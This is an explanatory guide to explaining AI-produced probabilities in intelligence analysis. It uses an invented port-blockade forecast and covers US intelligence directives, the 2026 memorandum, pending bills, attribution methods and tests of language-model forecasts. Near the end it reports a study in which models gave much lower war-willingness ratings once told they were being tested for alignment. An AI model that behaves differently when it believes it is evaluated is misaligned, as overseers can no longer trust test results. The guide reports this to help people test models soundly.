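- When relevant, agencies must design and deploy AI so that staff can meet analytic standards, including Directives 203 and 206.
- Agencies must be able to audit a system's performance and its compliance with guidance, and must do so periodically.
- Staff must be able to review a system's findings, challenge them, and reject or replace them when appropriate. They remain responsible for any analysis that draws on AI.
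- Agencies must keep data traceable from a system's inputs to its outputs, as far as practicable.
- People who receive data that AI produced or substantially influenced must be told so, for example by a watermark, unless security prevents it.

None of these clauses requires anyone to explain how a system arrived at a particular output, so a language model that nobody can explain could satisfy all three. An auditor can check performance by comparing a year of forecasts with what happened. A log of the reports that went in can satisfy the traceability clause, even if nobody knows what the model did with them. An analyst can reject the 27% because it looks too high, without knowing how the system produced it.

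The first clause may be more demanding. If the operator can't identify the assumptions behind a number, the system arguably doesn't let staff meet the standard on assumptions. An agency that accepted this reading would have to reject some systems or limit their use. However, the phrase "when relevant" allows it to decide otherwise, and the directive doesn't describe how to test whether a system meets the clause.

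Apart from its section on the risk management framework, Directive 505 does not apply to AI that is free to the public, that the agency has not modified, and that staff use lawfully on the same terms as everyone else. Most of the directive might therefore not apply to an analyst who asked a free chatbot about the blockade, but Directive 203 would still apply once the answer went into an assessment.

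Older guidance does address explainability. The intelligence community's web page *AI Ethics* lists a 2020 ethics framework and a separate set of principles. The framework asks agencies to use explainable methods as far as practicable, so that users can understand how and why a system generated its output. Directive 505 requires agencies to follow such ethics guidance as part of their safeguards for privacy and civil liberties. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies, Standards*, a federal statute also ties the Director's AI policies to that guidance. This guidance provides an official basis for asking how a system reached a probability of 27%, but "as far as practicable" is a weak condition when the system is a large language model.

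### The June 2026 memorandum

Directive 505 tells agencies to base their risk management and impact assessments on National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in October 2024, and on a companion framework. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance".

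Memorandum 11 tells agencies to adopt AI faster and to make sure the systems they adopt are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines a reliable system as one that performs as required, without failure, under given conditions, and a robust system as one that maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside its intended use. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue given objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it when necessary.

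The words "explainability" and "interpretability" do not appear in the memorandum. If the port system forecast well, kept working when a satellite feed failed, followed its operators' settings and could be switched off, it would have a good claim to all four qualities, even if nobody could explain why it gave 27% rather than 15%. Interpretability research might help to show that a system is steerable, since its internal behaviour is hard to check from outside, but the memorandum lets agencies show this in other ways.

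Two former officials assessed the memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, takes the four words to mean a system that is secure, tested before use, monitored while it runs and easy to cut off when it goes wrong. He adds that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it. Michael Horowitz, formerly of the Pentagon, sees more continuity with the Biden policy than change, particularly in keeping people accountable, but doubts whether everyone will trust this White House to carry it out. The privacy campaigners at EPIC are harsher, writing in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

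Nguyen's reading fits the definitions well and describes oversight of a system over its lifetime. It is less useful to a decision-maker with one forecast and one decision to make. Testing before use can show that a system's forecasts are generally sound, but it can't rule out that this month's 27% rests on a planted report.

Directive 505 probably still stands. It cites the National Security Act and other laws as its authority, not the 2024 memorandum, and ODNI's official list still included it in mid-July 2026, along with Directives 203 and 206. A strict reader could argue that it counts as "associated guidance", because it was written partly to carry out the memorandum. More likely, its rules on analysis, auditing and challenge survive, while its risk management rules refer to a framework that no longer exists. The directive makes a chief AI officer for the intelligence community accountable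 for carrying it out, but Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* reported that it was unclear in the summer of 2026 whether anyone held that post.

New rules may settle some of this. The White House set two rounds of deadlines that matter to operators:

| Due date | What officials had to produce |
|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 | A policy on the use of AI in national security systems, and a classified annex to the memorandum |
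| 3 October 2026 | Standard methods for testing and evaluating AI, a joint strategy for managing its risks, and training for staff on its abilities and limits |

It is unclear whether officials met either deadline, and some of these documents may never become public. The policy due in September is partly the responsibility of the Committee on National Security Systems, which President Trump re-established that June (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*). Agencies must then revise their own rules to match. In March, ODNI was already drafting a policy framework and standards to speed up AI adoption (Defense One, 2026, *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption*). Until the new rules are public, an operator's safest course is to follow Directives 203, 206 and 505 as they stand.

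### Bills before Congress

Congress may soon write most of Directive 203, which sets the analytic standards, into law. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would do this for assessments that combine several types of intelligence, and would change "should" to "shall" in many places. Analysts would have to use the directive's probability terms, and most assessments would need a separate section explaining their sourcing, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives and any change from earlier judgments.

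An operator who relied on an AI system would find that section hard to write without knowing which factors produced the number. Assessments under 300 words and anything produced for the President's Daily Brief would be exempt. The president could therefore receive the 27% without the section, even though a desk officer would receive both.

The same bill would require agencies to review whether their tests and benchmarks keep up with the AI systems they use, and to study whether to mark AI-generated information throughout its life. For intelligence that could inform lethal targeting, a label would have to name the model, its task and a person who can answer questions about its data and performance. Such a label would also suit the port forecast, but the bill does not require one for ordinary assessments. The bill's rules for AI agents also exclude systems that only advise a person, as a forecasting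 system does.

Another section would direct the intelligence agencies' research arm to study, if money is available, how the agencies' use of AI could lead to accidental escalation with another country. One scenario it would have to examine is an analytic judgment that fails to weigh alternative explanations properly. In the port case, a system could classify a naval exercise as preparation for a blockade, and a government could send warships in response.

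Of the bill's provisions, a review of AI used for targeting comes closest to requiring an explanation. The National Intelligence Council would have to study how advanced models could cause errors, and identify the specific point and cause of each error. This would be a single study, so it would not create a continuing duty for operators to trace the outputs they use.

The House version puts more weight on adoption. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) lists a large increase in funding for advanced AI models, a chief AI officer for the intelligence community and a wider role for the NSA's AI Security Center. Writing the chief AI officer's position into law would at least make clear who is accountable for the rules.

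The House committee approved its bill in July 2026. The Senate bill was still waiting for a vote as of 5 August, the date of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Congress passed the previous two intelligence authorization acts as parts of the annual defence bill, so the progress of this year's defence bill matters too. By mid-October, the defence bill had passed the full House but only a committee in the Senate (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

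## Explaining a probability from a statistical model or a simulation

An operator can change one input or rule in a statistical model or a simulation, run it again and see how far the probability moves. This is harder to do cleanly with a language model. These experiments provide much of the information Directive 203 requires, such as the effect of a wrong assumption. In the invented port case, they can show what raised the probability to 27% and how much of that figure depends on somebody's guess.

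### Dividing the 27% among its inputs

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs, giving each a numerical contribution. Suppose the port model uses only two inputs, satellite data on A's troop movements and data on merchant shipping. The operator runs the model four times, and replaces an input with its ordinary value to see what the model does without that input. The results in this example are invented.

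| Inputs the model receives | Probability of a blockade |
|---|---|
| Neither (the base rate) | 5% |
| Troop movements only | 15% |
| Shipping data only | 10% |
| Both | 27% |

Together the inputs raise the probability by 22 percentage points, but the share that belongs to each depends on which one the operator adds first. Troop movements add 10 points on their own and 17 if the shipping data are already there. Shipping data add 5 points on their own and 12 after the troop movements. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game, is the average over all the possible orders:

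troop movements: (10 + 17) / 2 = 13.5 points

shipping data: (5 + 12) / 2 = 8.5 points

The two contributions add up to 22. SHAP, a popular method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies the same idea to machine learning. For a model with n inputs, the contribution of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out j, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only those inputs. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. An exact answer needs 2ⁿ values of v, which is four for two inputs and more than a billion for 30. Software therefore usually samples the sets or uses shortcuts that exist for some models, such as decision trees.

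Seven of the 22 points appear only when both inputs are present, and the Shapley value splits them equally. These points can appear even if the model has learned nothing special about the combination. A 5% probability is odds of 1 to 19. Troop movements alone multiply those odds by about 3.4, and shipping data alone by about 2.1. Multiplying the odds by both gives a probability of 27%. A simple model that weights each input, adds the results and converts the total into a probability would therefore produce these figures. For such a model, the operator can report the two multipliers without splitting any points between the inputs.

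The right baseline depends on the question. If an official asks why the figure has risen from 12% last month to 27%, the operator should measure the contributions from last month's values instead of the ordinary ones, which give 5%. The contributions will then add up to the 15-point rise.

### What the contributions leave out

The 13.5 points describe the model, and an analyst may learn little about state A from them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, explains that most attributions measure associations, which have a causal meaning only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. As with the recall of reservists earlier, persuading A to withdraw its troops would lower the model's probability but might not make a blockade less likely. The contributions also do not show whether the data are sound. Inflatable tanks would contribute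 the same 13.5 points if the satellite software counted them as real.

Another gap in feature attribution is that it explains how a model uses its inputs but not how training led the model to use them that way. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) distinguishes these two kinds of explanation. If a military robot mistakes a turtle for a weapon, investigators will want to know which parts of the picture it relied on. They will also want to know what in its training led to the mistake, since that may show where else it will go wrong.

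Sheh and Monteath also mention Explainable AI, a programme begun in 2017 by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Some of its teams examined trained neural networks from the inside, and others trained networks to produce explanations along with their answers. Sheh and Monteath point out that even then, nothing guaranteed that an explanation came from the same operations as the decision.

The operator also has to decide how to represent a missing input. One approach fills the gap with values from all the past data, whatever the other inputs are. Another uses only past cases that resemble the present one in the remaining inputs. The two approaches give the same answer if the inputs are independent, but shipping usually falls when troops gather, so the answers can differ here. Suppose the second approach gives 18% for troop movements alone and 20% for shipping data alone, while the forecasts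 with neither input and with both stay at 5% and 27%. Troop movements then contribute 10 percentage points and shipping data 12, so shipping becomes the more important input even though the model and its forecast have not changed.

People also tend to read more into a contribution than it contains. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. For a patient aged 43, age contributes −0.22, and for one aged 53 it contributes nothing. The doctor might conclude that:

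- similar patients have similar contributions for age
- the first patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53
- predicted risk rises with age in general

All three can be false. In one of their examples, the contributions rise with age, but the model's prediction for the patient falls if only the age changes. Age also alters the contributions of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise. The second and third conclusions are safe only if the model is additive, meaning its output is a sum of separate effects, one for each input.

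The proposed remedy is an "explanation card" that the model's provider fills in. For each input, the card plots the contributions for the 50 most similar cases and adds a band showing how much the prediction changes when that input changes. The reader can trust the obvious interpretation if the band is narrow, but should be wary of it if the band is wide. An agency buying a forecasting system could ask the supplier for such a card, since the supplier knows the model best.

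An important input can even have a contribution of zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) presents small models in which this happens, and the invented model below follows the same pattern. Its two inputs are the weather and whether A has recalled its reservists, and all four combinations were equally common in the past.

| | Calm weather | Storms |
|---|---|---|
| Reservists recalled | 27% | 27% |
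| No recall | 36% | 0% |

The reservists have been recalled and the weather is calm. The average of the four cells is 22.5%. Adding the recall first raises this to 27%, a gain of 4.5 points. Adding the weather first raises it from 22.5% to 31.5%, and adding the recall then lowers it to 27%, a loss of 4.5 points. Averaged over the two orders, the recall contributes zero and the weather contributes 4.5 points. However, once A has recalled its reservists, the model gives 27% whatever the weather, so an operator who relied on these contributions would monitor the forecast unnecessarily.

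### Disagreement between methods

SHAP is one of many attribution methods. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near one case, and gradient methods measure how steeply the output changes as each input changes. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools, and 21 had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The explanations differed in which inputs mattered most, how those inputs were ordered, or whether an input raised or lowered the result.

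The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. On a neural network trained with the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced rankings that ran in opposite directions for several defendants. The methods disagreed more on a model that classified news articles, where each word was an input. In most comparisons, less than a tenth of the leading words had the same rank under both methods. But LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely on images that the researchers had divided into large patches. In 86% of responses to an online survey, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle a disagreement.

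Some of these conflicts are harmless because the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only if both methods use the same baseline and treat missing inputs the same way. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices. An operator who follows this advice can at least find out why two rankings differ, but an official who sees only one ranking will not know that another was possible.

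### What attribution cannot do

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more serious limit. They studied whether feature attributions can show how a model responds to small changes in one input, for example whether a few more troops would raise or lower the probability of a blockade. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the inputs' contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average over a baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's contribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the current case.

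Let specificity be the guaranteed chance of recognising a model whose output rises with troop numbers, and sensitivity the guaranteed chance of recognising one whose output falls. For any test that uses only the contributions,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss does equally well. The proof works because a contribution depends partly on what the model does far from the current case. Someone could leave the model unchanged near today's troop numbers and change it elsewhere to give the contribution any value. Troop movements could therefore contribute 13.5 points in each of two models, even though more troops would raise the probability in one and lower it in the other.

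The theorem applies only to model types flexible enough to be reshaped in this way, which include most neural networks but not linear models. It also describes a worst case that real training might never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested whether the problem arises in practice by training ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Gradient methods and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

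*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It defines an explanation as informative if learning it leaves a simpler set of models that could have produced the prediction. By this definition, SHAP explanations are not informative for decision trees in general, but they are for shallow trees, which are easier to understand without attribution.

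Correlated inputs cause a separate problem. Suppose fuel deliveries to A's army almost always rise and fall with its troop movements. If a developer trains the model twice, changing only the random numbers that start the training, one version may rely mainly on troops and the other mainly on fuel, with equal accuracy. A faithful ranking must put troops first for one version and fuel first for the other. No single ranking can then be faithful, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved this and checked the proof by computer. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) also reports that equally accurate models had different SHAP values and sometimes ranked the inputs differently.

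This does not make the ranking wrong for the particular model that produced the 27%, but it could easily mislead an operator who has to explain why the assessment changed since last month. If the supplier retrained the model in between, fuel might replace troops at the top of the list even though nothing had happened in A. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the contributions over at least 25 retrained models, which brought reversals below 1%. The drawback is that interchangeable inputs end up tied. Another option is to give one contribution to "military activity" as a whole, because officials rarely need to know how much trucks and fuel each contributed. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports this approach, showing that just one group of correlated inputs can make attribution to single inputs fail, and that attribution to groups can succeed.

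Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model many times to answer questions about what would happen if an input changed. In their example, a user wants to know whether a 5% change in ten inputs would move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs would detect this over 90% of the time without false alarms, provided that the output cannot change too steeply. A small statistical model can complete that many runs in seconds. An official who asks what would happen if A withdrew half its troops should therefore get the result of a new run. The operator should also change the fuel deliveries to match, because the model's training data probably include no case of half the troops using all the fuel.

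### A public conflict forecaster

Outsiders can try much of this on VIEWS, the conflict forecasting system. Its forecasts and the code that produces them are public, according to PRIO (2026), and the documentation in the VIEWS code repository lists the inputs and algorithm of each component model. The VIEWS team's *Forecasting fatalities* (2022) describes a version with 48 component models for countries, built from nine sets of inputs. The system combines their forecasts and then calibrates the result. To explain one forecast, an operator would need each input's contribution within each component model, the weight of that model and the effect of the calibration. All of this can be done with the public code, but it takes much more work than dividing 22 points between two inputs.

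The team also built surrogates, simpler models meant to show the main drivers of conflict. Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another applies here, because a surrogate can give the right forecast for different reasons than the original model. A surrogate is a reasonable guide to what usually matters, but weaker evidence about a single forecast.

Past violence is the most important predictor in the VIEWS models, and every component model described in the 2022 report uses it. In a talk, Hegre (2023), who leads the VIEWS team, gave conflict history an importance score of 0.877, compared with 0.360 for conflict in neighbouring countries and 0.123 for democracy. He also said that the onset of a conflict is very hard to forecast. This difficulty is to be expected from a model that relies so much on conflict history. If the port model relied as heavily on past fighting and A had never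 fought B, its 27% would deserve extra scrutiny.

The 2022 report also shows why somebody has to inspect the data as well as the model. In the first half of 2000, about 48,000 people died in fighting on the border between Ethiopia and Eritrea. The researchers who recorded the deaths could not date each battle, and the software assigned all the deaths to June. Similar handling of annual figures produced false spikes in Syria. Even a perfect attribution would have reported the contribution of a false spike in June. The VIEWS team found these problems by examining the data and said it would correct them.

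Some researchers want explanations that connect a forecast with theories of conflict. Mittermaier's *The role of theory in conflict prediction* (2026) uses forecasts of communal violence in West Africa to test the common method of building one model for each theory and comparing the models' accuracy. The models differed only when their inputs were artificially restricted. The University of the Bundeswehr Munich's summary describes the alternative of training one model on all the inputs, then dividing its prediction among groups of inputs that correspond to theoretical concepts, such as economic conditions. Intelligence analysts would also find such groups easier to compare with other reporting.

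Governments have shown interest in this work. The UK government helped pay for the 2022 version of VIEWS. *Integrating XAI for Predictive Conflict Analytics* (2024) describes a conflict forecaster that researchers built with Italy's foreign ministry. The forecaster uses the type of neural network behind today's language models, and the researchers chose Integrated Gradients to explain it. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers this method, so an official should not use the method's contributions to predict how the forecast would change if events changed.

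### Sampling error and assumption error

If a simulation produced the 27%, the operator can read the record of any run and see how the blockade came about. It is harder to judge how far to trust the count of 2,700 blockades in 10,000 runs. *To Know What You Do Not Know* (van Gerwen, Constantino and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI in threat intelligence, separates uncertainty due to randomness from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. A simulation has a version of each, and more information may reduce the second.

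Sampling error comes from the random numbers. For a frequency p in n independent runs, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

which gives the margin of about 0.9 percentage points mentioned earlier. Assumption error comes from the rules and from the probabilities that people put into them. Suppose nobody knows whether A's leaders would accept a clash with B's navy, so the builders let the computer decide at the start of each run, with a 50% chance either way. A blockade follows in 9% of the runs in which they would avoid a clash and in 45% of those in which they would accept one:

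0.5 × 9% + 0.5 × 45% = 27%

An analyst who knows A well might put the chance that its leaders would accept a clash at 70%. The result is then

0.3 × 9% + 0.7 × 45% = 34.2%

The change of 7.2 points is about eight times the sampling margin. An assessment that reported "27%, plus or minus 0.9" would be arithmetically correct but would badly mislead readers about A.

In the earlier example, a $25 million shipment of fuel was worth sending if the probability of a blockade was above 25%. The simulation gives 25% when the weight on the assumption is about 44%, so the operator can tell the official that the decision depends on whether A's leaders are more than about 44% likely to accept a clash. Analysts can look for evidence about that, such as how A behaved in earlier confrontations at sea. The $10 million shipment was worth sending if the probability was above 10%. A weight of 3% is enough for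 that, so there is little point in arguing about the weight.

### Measuring how much an assumption matters

Real simulations contain dozens of assumptions, and the operator needs to know which to examine first. Variance decomposition is the standard way to compare them. It measures the total variation in the results and divides it among its sources.

Count each run as 1 if it ends in a blockade and 0 if it does not. The total variance is

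0.27 × 0.73 = 0.1971

The two groups of runs average 0.09 and 0.45, each 0.18 away from the overall average of 0.27. The variance between the groups is therefore 0.18², or 0.0324. Dividing this by the total variance gives 0.164, the first-order sensitivity index of the assumption about A's leaders. The assumption therefore accounts for about 16% of the variance. The other 84% comes from chance events within the runs, such as a collision between two patrol boats.

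The assumption changes the probability from 9% to 45%, a factor of five, but a reader who saw only the 16% might think it minor. The index is low because it measures how well the assumption predicts the ending of a single run, which is still very uncertain even when its probability is 45%. An official wants to know what could change the probability, so the operator should decompose the variance of the probability instead. When only one assumption is uncertain, it accounts for all of that variance.

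The method is more useful with a second assumption. Suppose the builders are also unsure whether an ally of B would keep its warships at home, and again give this a 50% chance.

| | Ally sends warships | Ally keeps them home | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's leaders avoid a clash | 4% | 14% | 9% |
| A's leaders accept a clash | 25% | 65% | 45% |
| Average | 14.5% | 39.5% | 27% |

The attitude of A's leaders accounts for 60% of the variance among the four probabilities, and the ally's decision accounts for 29%. The remaining 11% comes from the interaction between the two, because the ally's absence matters much more if A is willing to fight. A total-effect index adds the interaction to the share of each assumption involved, which gives 71% for A's leaders and 40% for the ally. These add up to more than 100% because the interaction is counted twice. An operator with one day to improve the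 estimate should spend it on the attitude of A's leaders.

Sensitivity indices depend on the weights that the builders chose. If the builders had given A's leaders only a 5% chance of accepting a clash, the first-order index for the original simulation would drop from 16% to about 6%, although the assumption would still change the probability fivefold. If they had never considered that A might accept a clash, the index would be zero, so the method can miss an assumption that everyone took for granted.

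The best protection is to compare the model with models built by other people. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub published a combined forecast each week and encouraged experienced readers to look at the individual models, whose spread reflected their different assumptions. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* invited researchers to forecast deaths in armed conflict with estimates of uncertainty, so their models can be compared in a similar way. If a second team's simulation gives 8% for the blockade, the operator should find out which rule differs between the simulations before sending either figure to an official. Agreement between the figures would not rule out an error, since both teams may share the same mistaken belief about A.

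### How a faulty explanation shows itself

Some faults may be deliberate rather than accidental. Günther and colleagues (2025) note that a dishonest provider can manipulate many attribution methods, so an operator shouldn't rely on the provider's explanation alone. The faults below leave signs that the operator can look for.

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The input data are wrong or duplicated | The contributions look normal, but the totals do not match the original reports |
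| The attribution hardly depends on the model | The contributions stay much the same after the operator replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers |
| The attribution hides an important input, by accident or design | The contribution is close to zero, but changing the input moves the probability in at least some situations |
| Correlated inputs share the credit arbitrarily | Their order changes when a developer retrains the model on the same data |
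| A reader treats an association as a cause | The assessment recommends removing an input to prevent the event, and the model is the only evidence |
| The simulation has too few runs | A second batch with new random numbers gives a clearly different frequency |
| The result depends on a guessed weight | Another reasonable weight moves the probability by much more than the sampling margin |
| Nobody varied a crucial assumption | The assumption is missing from the sensitivity analysis, and an independent model gives a very different probability |

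## Explaining a probability from a language model

A language model has no short equation or list of rules to inspect, so when it writes "27%", the operator has to investigate the number by running the model again with different wording, documents or facts and recording how the answer changes. The operator must also know what kind of probability the 27% is, because one model can give three different probabilities for the same event.

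### Three numbers for one question

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a score for every token that could come next and turns the scores into probabilities. The software then usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the operator asks whether A will blockade the port within 90 days and allows only "yes" or "no" as an answer. The probability the model assigns to "yes" is the token probability. The operator can also get a stated probability and a sampled frequency from the same model, and the three may differ widely.

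| Number | How the operator obtains it | Port case |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Read the probability of "yes" as the next token, if the supplier discloses it | 9% |
| Stated probability | Ask for a percentage and read the answer | 27% |
| Sampled frequency | Have the model write 1,000 accounts of the next 90 days and count those with a blockade | 3% |

The token probability depends heavily on the text that comes before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took answers that five open models had given to factual questions and measured the token probability of each answer after different prompts, keeping the answers and the stated probabilities fixed. The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which also asked for a confidence level. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the prompt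 reversed whether the token probability or the stated probability was better calibrated. An operator who reports a token probability therefore has to report the full prompt too.

For a one-word answer, repeated sampling at the standard setting should reproduce the token probability. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) compared the two over 1,000 runs in a simulated shopping study and found nearly identical averages. A written account of 90 days is different, because whether it contains a blockade depends on hundreds of token choices.

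The stated probability can differ from the sampled frequency even when the model has been told the correct probabilities. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 runs. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of runs.

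The mismatch seems to come partly from the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. In one family of open models, Jang and colleagues found that it grew at every stage of this training, from 0.236 to 0.442 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small model that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time, and the model assigned heads a probability of 67.8%. Further training cut that probability to 4.1%, but the best method without training removed only 19% of the error in their tests.

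GPT-4o is an old model and the one in the coin experiment is tiny, so an operator should test the model in use. The operator can tell the model that an imaginary event has a 27% chance of happening and ask it, in 200 separate runs, to randomly choose whether the event happens. The event should happen in about 54 runs. If it happens in none, the 3% in the table may mean only that the model keeps writing the most typical story.

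In some comparisons, stated probabilities have matched human data better than sampled ones. On 100 opinion-poll questions, Jang and colleagues more than halved the error by asking for the whole distribution of answers instead of simulating respondents one at a time. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compared the two methods in 120 settings. Stated distributions better predicted how people's judgments would divide, while sampling better predicted the majority judgment. Neither study concerned future events, so these results are only a weak reason to prefer the stated 27% to the sampled 3%.

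### A setting that changes the frequency

A sampled frequency also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours the likeliest tokens. If zᵢ is the model's score for token i and T is the temperature, the probability of choosing that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum covers all the tokens that could come next. As *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) points out, dividing every score by the same number never changes their order. It only sharpens or flattens the preferences that the model already has. For a choice between two options, one of which has probability p at temperature 1, the formula becomes

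p(T) = p^(1/T) / [ p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T) ]

A probability of 27% is odds of 27 to 73, or about 0.37. Changing the model's temperature changes this probability even when nothing about state A has changed. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, which gives 12%, and a temperature of 2 takes their square root, which gives 38%.

In a longer account, lowering the temperature can have the opposite effect. Suppose a blockade happens only if three choices in the story all go towards it, and each does so with a probability of 64.6% at temperature 1. The probability of a blockade is then also 27%. But each choice is now more likely than not to go towards the blockade, so a lower temperature makes the blockade more likely.

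| Temperature | One choice decides | Three choices must all go towards a blockade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 46% |
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 38% | 19% |

An operator therefore can't correct a sampled frequency for temperature without knowing how the stories reach a blockade. Raising the temperature also can't repair the sampling failure in GPT-4o. On some tasks, Jang and colleagues found a gap of 14 between the model's two highest scores. A 70/30 split would need a temperature of about 17, but the supplier allowed a maximum of 2.

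A language model's stated probabilities can barely change even as its answers vary more from run to run. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a small forecasting model on 296 questions, with ten runs per question at each temperature. As the temperature rose, the share of runs that agreed on the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, but the model's average stated confidence stayed near 50%. Its accuracy was about 37%.

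Some suppliers do not let users choose the temperature. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) could not set it for the GPT-5.6 and Claude models they tested in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. An operator who uses such a model has to record the version and date instead, and accept that the supplier may change the setting.

### Repeating and rewording the question

The easiest test is to ask the same question again in new sessions. If 20 runs give probabilities between 22% and 33%, the operator can report the average and the range. If they run from 5% to 60%, the model has not produced a usable estimate, and the original 27% was only the result of the first run.

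In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of stability on questions close to intelligence work. They took 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, varied the country and the wording, and asked eight models each version five times with the options in random order. On questions about escalating a crisis, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and neither in others.

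A stable answer may still be a poor one. In Andrews and Sarkar's work, the open model GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, but its probabilities for related events still contradicted each other, so averaging more runs helped very little.

Next, the operator rewords the question without changing its meaning. The answer should stay similar when "How likely is a blockade?" becomes "What is the probability of a blockade?", or when the same reports appear in a different order. The operator also removes any sentence that reveals what they hope or fear. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes to questions about stock returns, such as one saying that the requester's phone battery was at 70%. Most of the notes made the forecasts significantly less consistent with one another, and the worst increased the inconsistency about tenfold.

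An irrelevant sentence in the prompt can also change the answer itself. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were, as a national leader, to start a war. Adding one sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average rating from 20.72 to 7.29, and every model's rating fell. An operator testing a forecast should therefore avoid mentioning the test in the prompt.

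### Checking related probabilities against each other

Some sets of probabilities cannot all be right, whatever happens in A. If the model gives 27% for a blockade within 90 days and 78% for no blockade in that period, the two add up to 105%. If it gives 30% for a blockade within 30 days and 27% within 90, it has given the shorter period a higher probability than the longer one that includes it. The operator can find such contradictions straight away, which is valuable for an event as rare as a blockade.

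A harder check splits the question into cases. The operator asks, in separate sessions, how likely A's leaders are to accept a naval clash and how likely a blockade is in each case. Suppose the model answers 60%, then 45% if they would accept one and 9% if they would not:

0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 9% = 30.6%

The direct answer was 27%, so the two routes differ by 3.6 percentage points. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) ran this check on seven current models, using questions in which the model had to infer a hidden fact from records, such as whether a news source was careful. For the best two, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, direct answers differed from the models' own calculations by less than 2 percentage points on average. The models almost always passed simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 100%. Most failures came from reasoning through the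 hidden fact, especially when the evidence was in words and the event required several things to be true, as in many intelligence questions.

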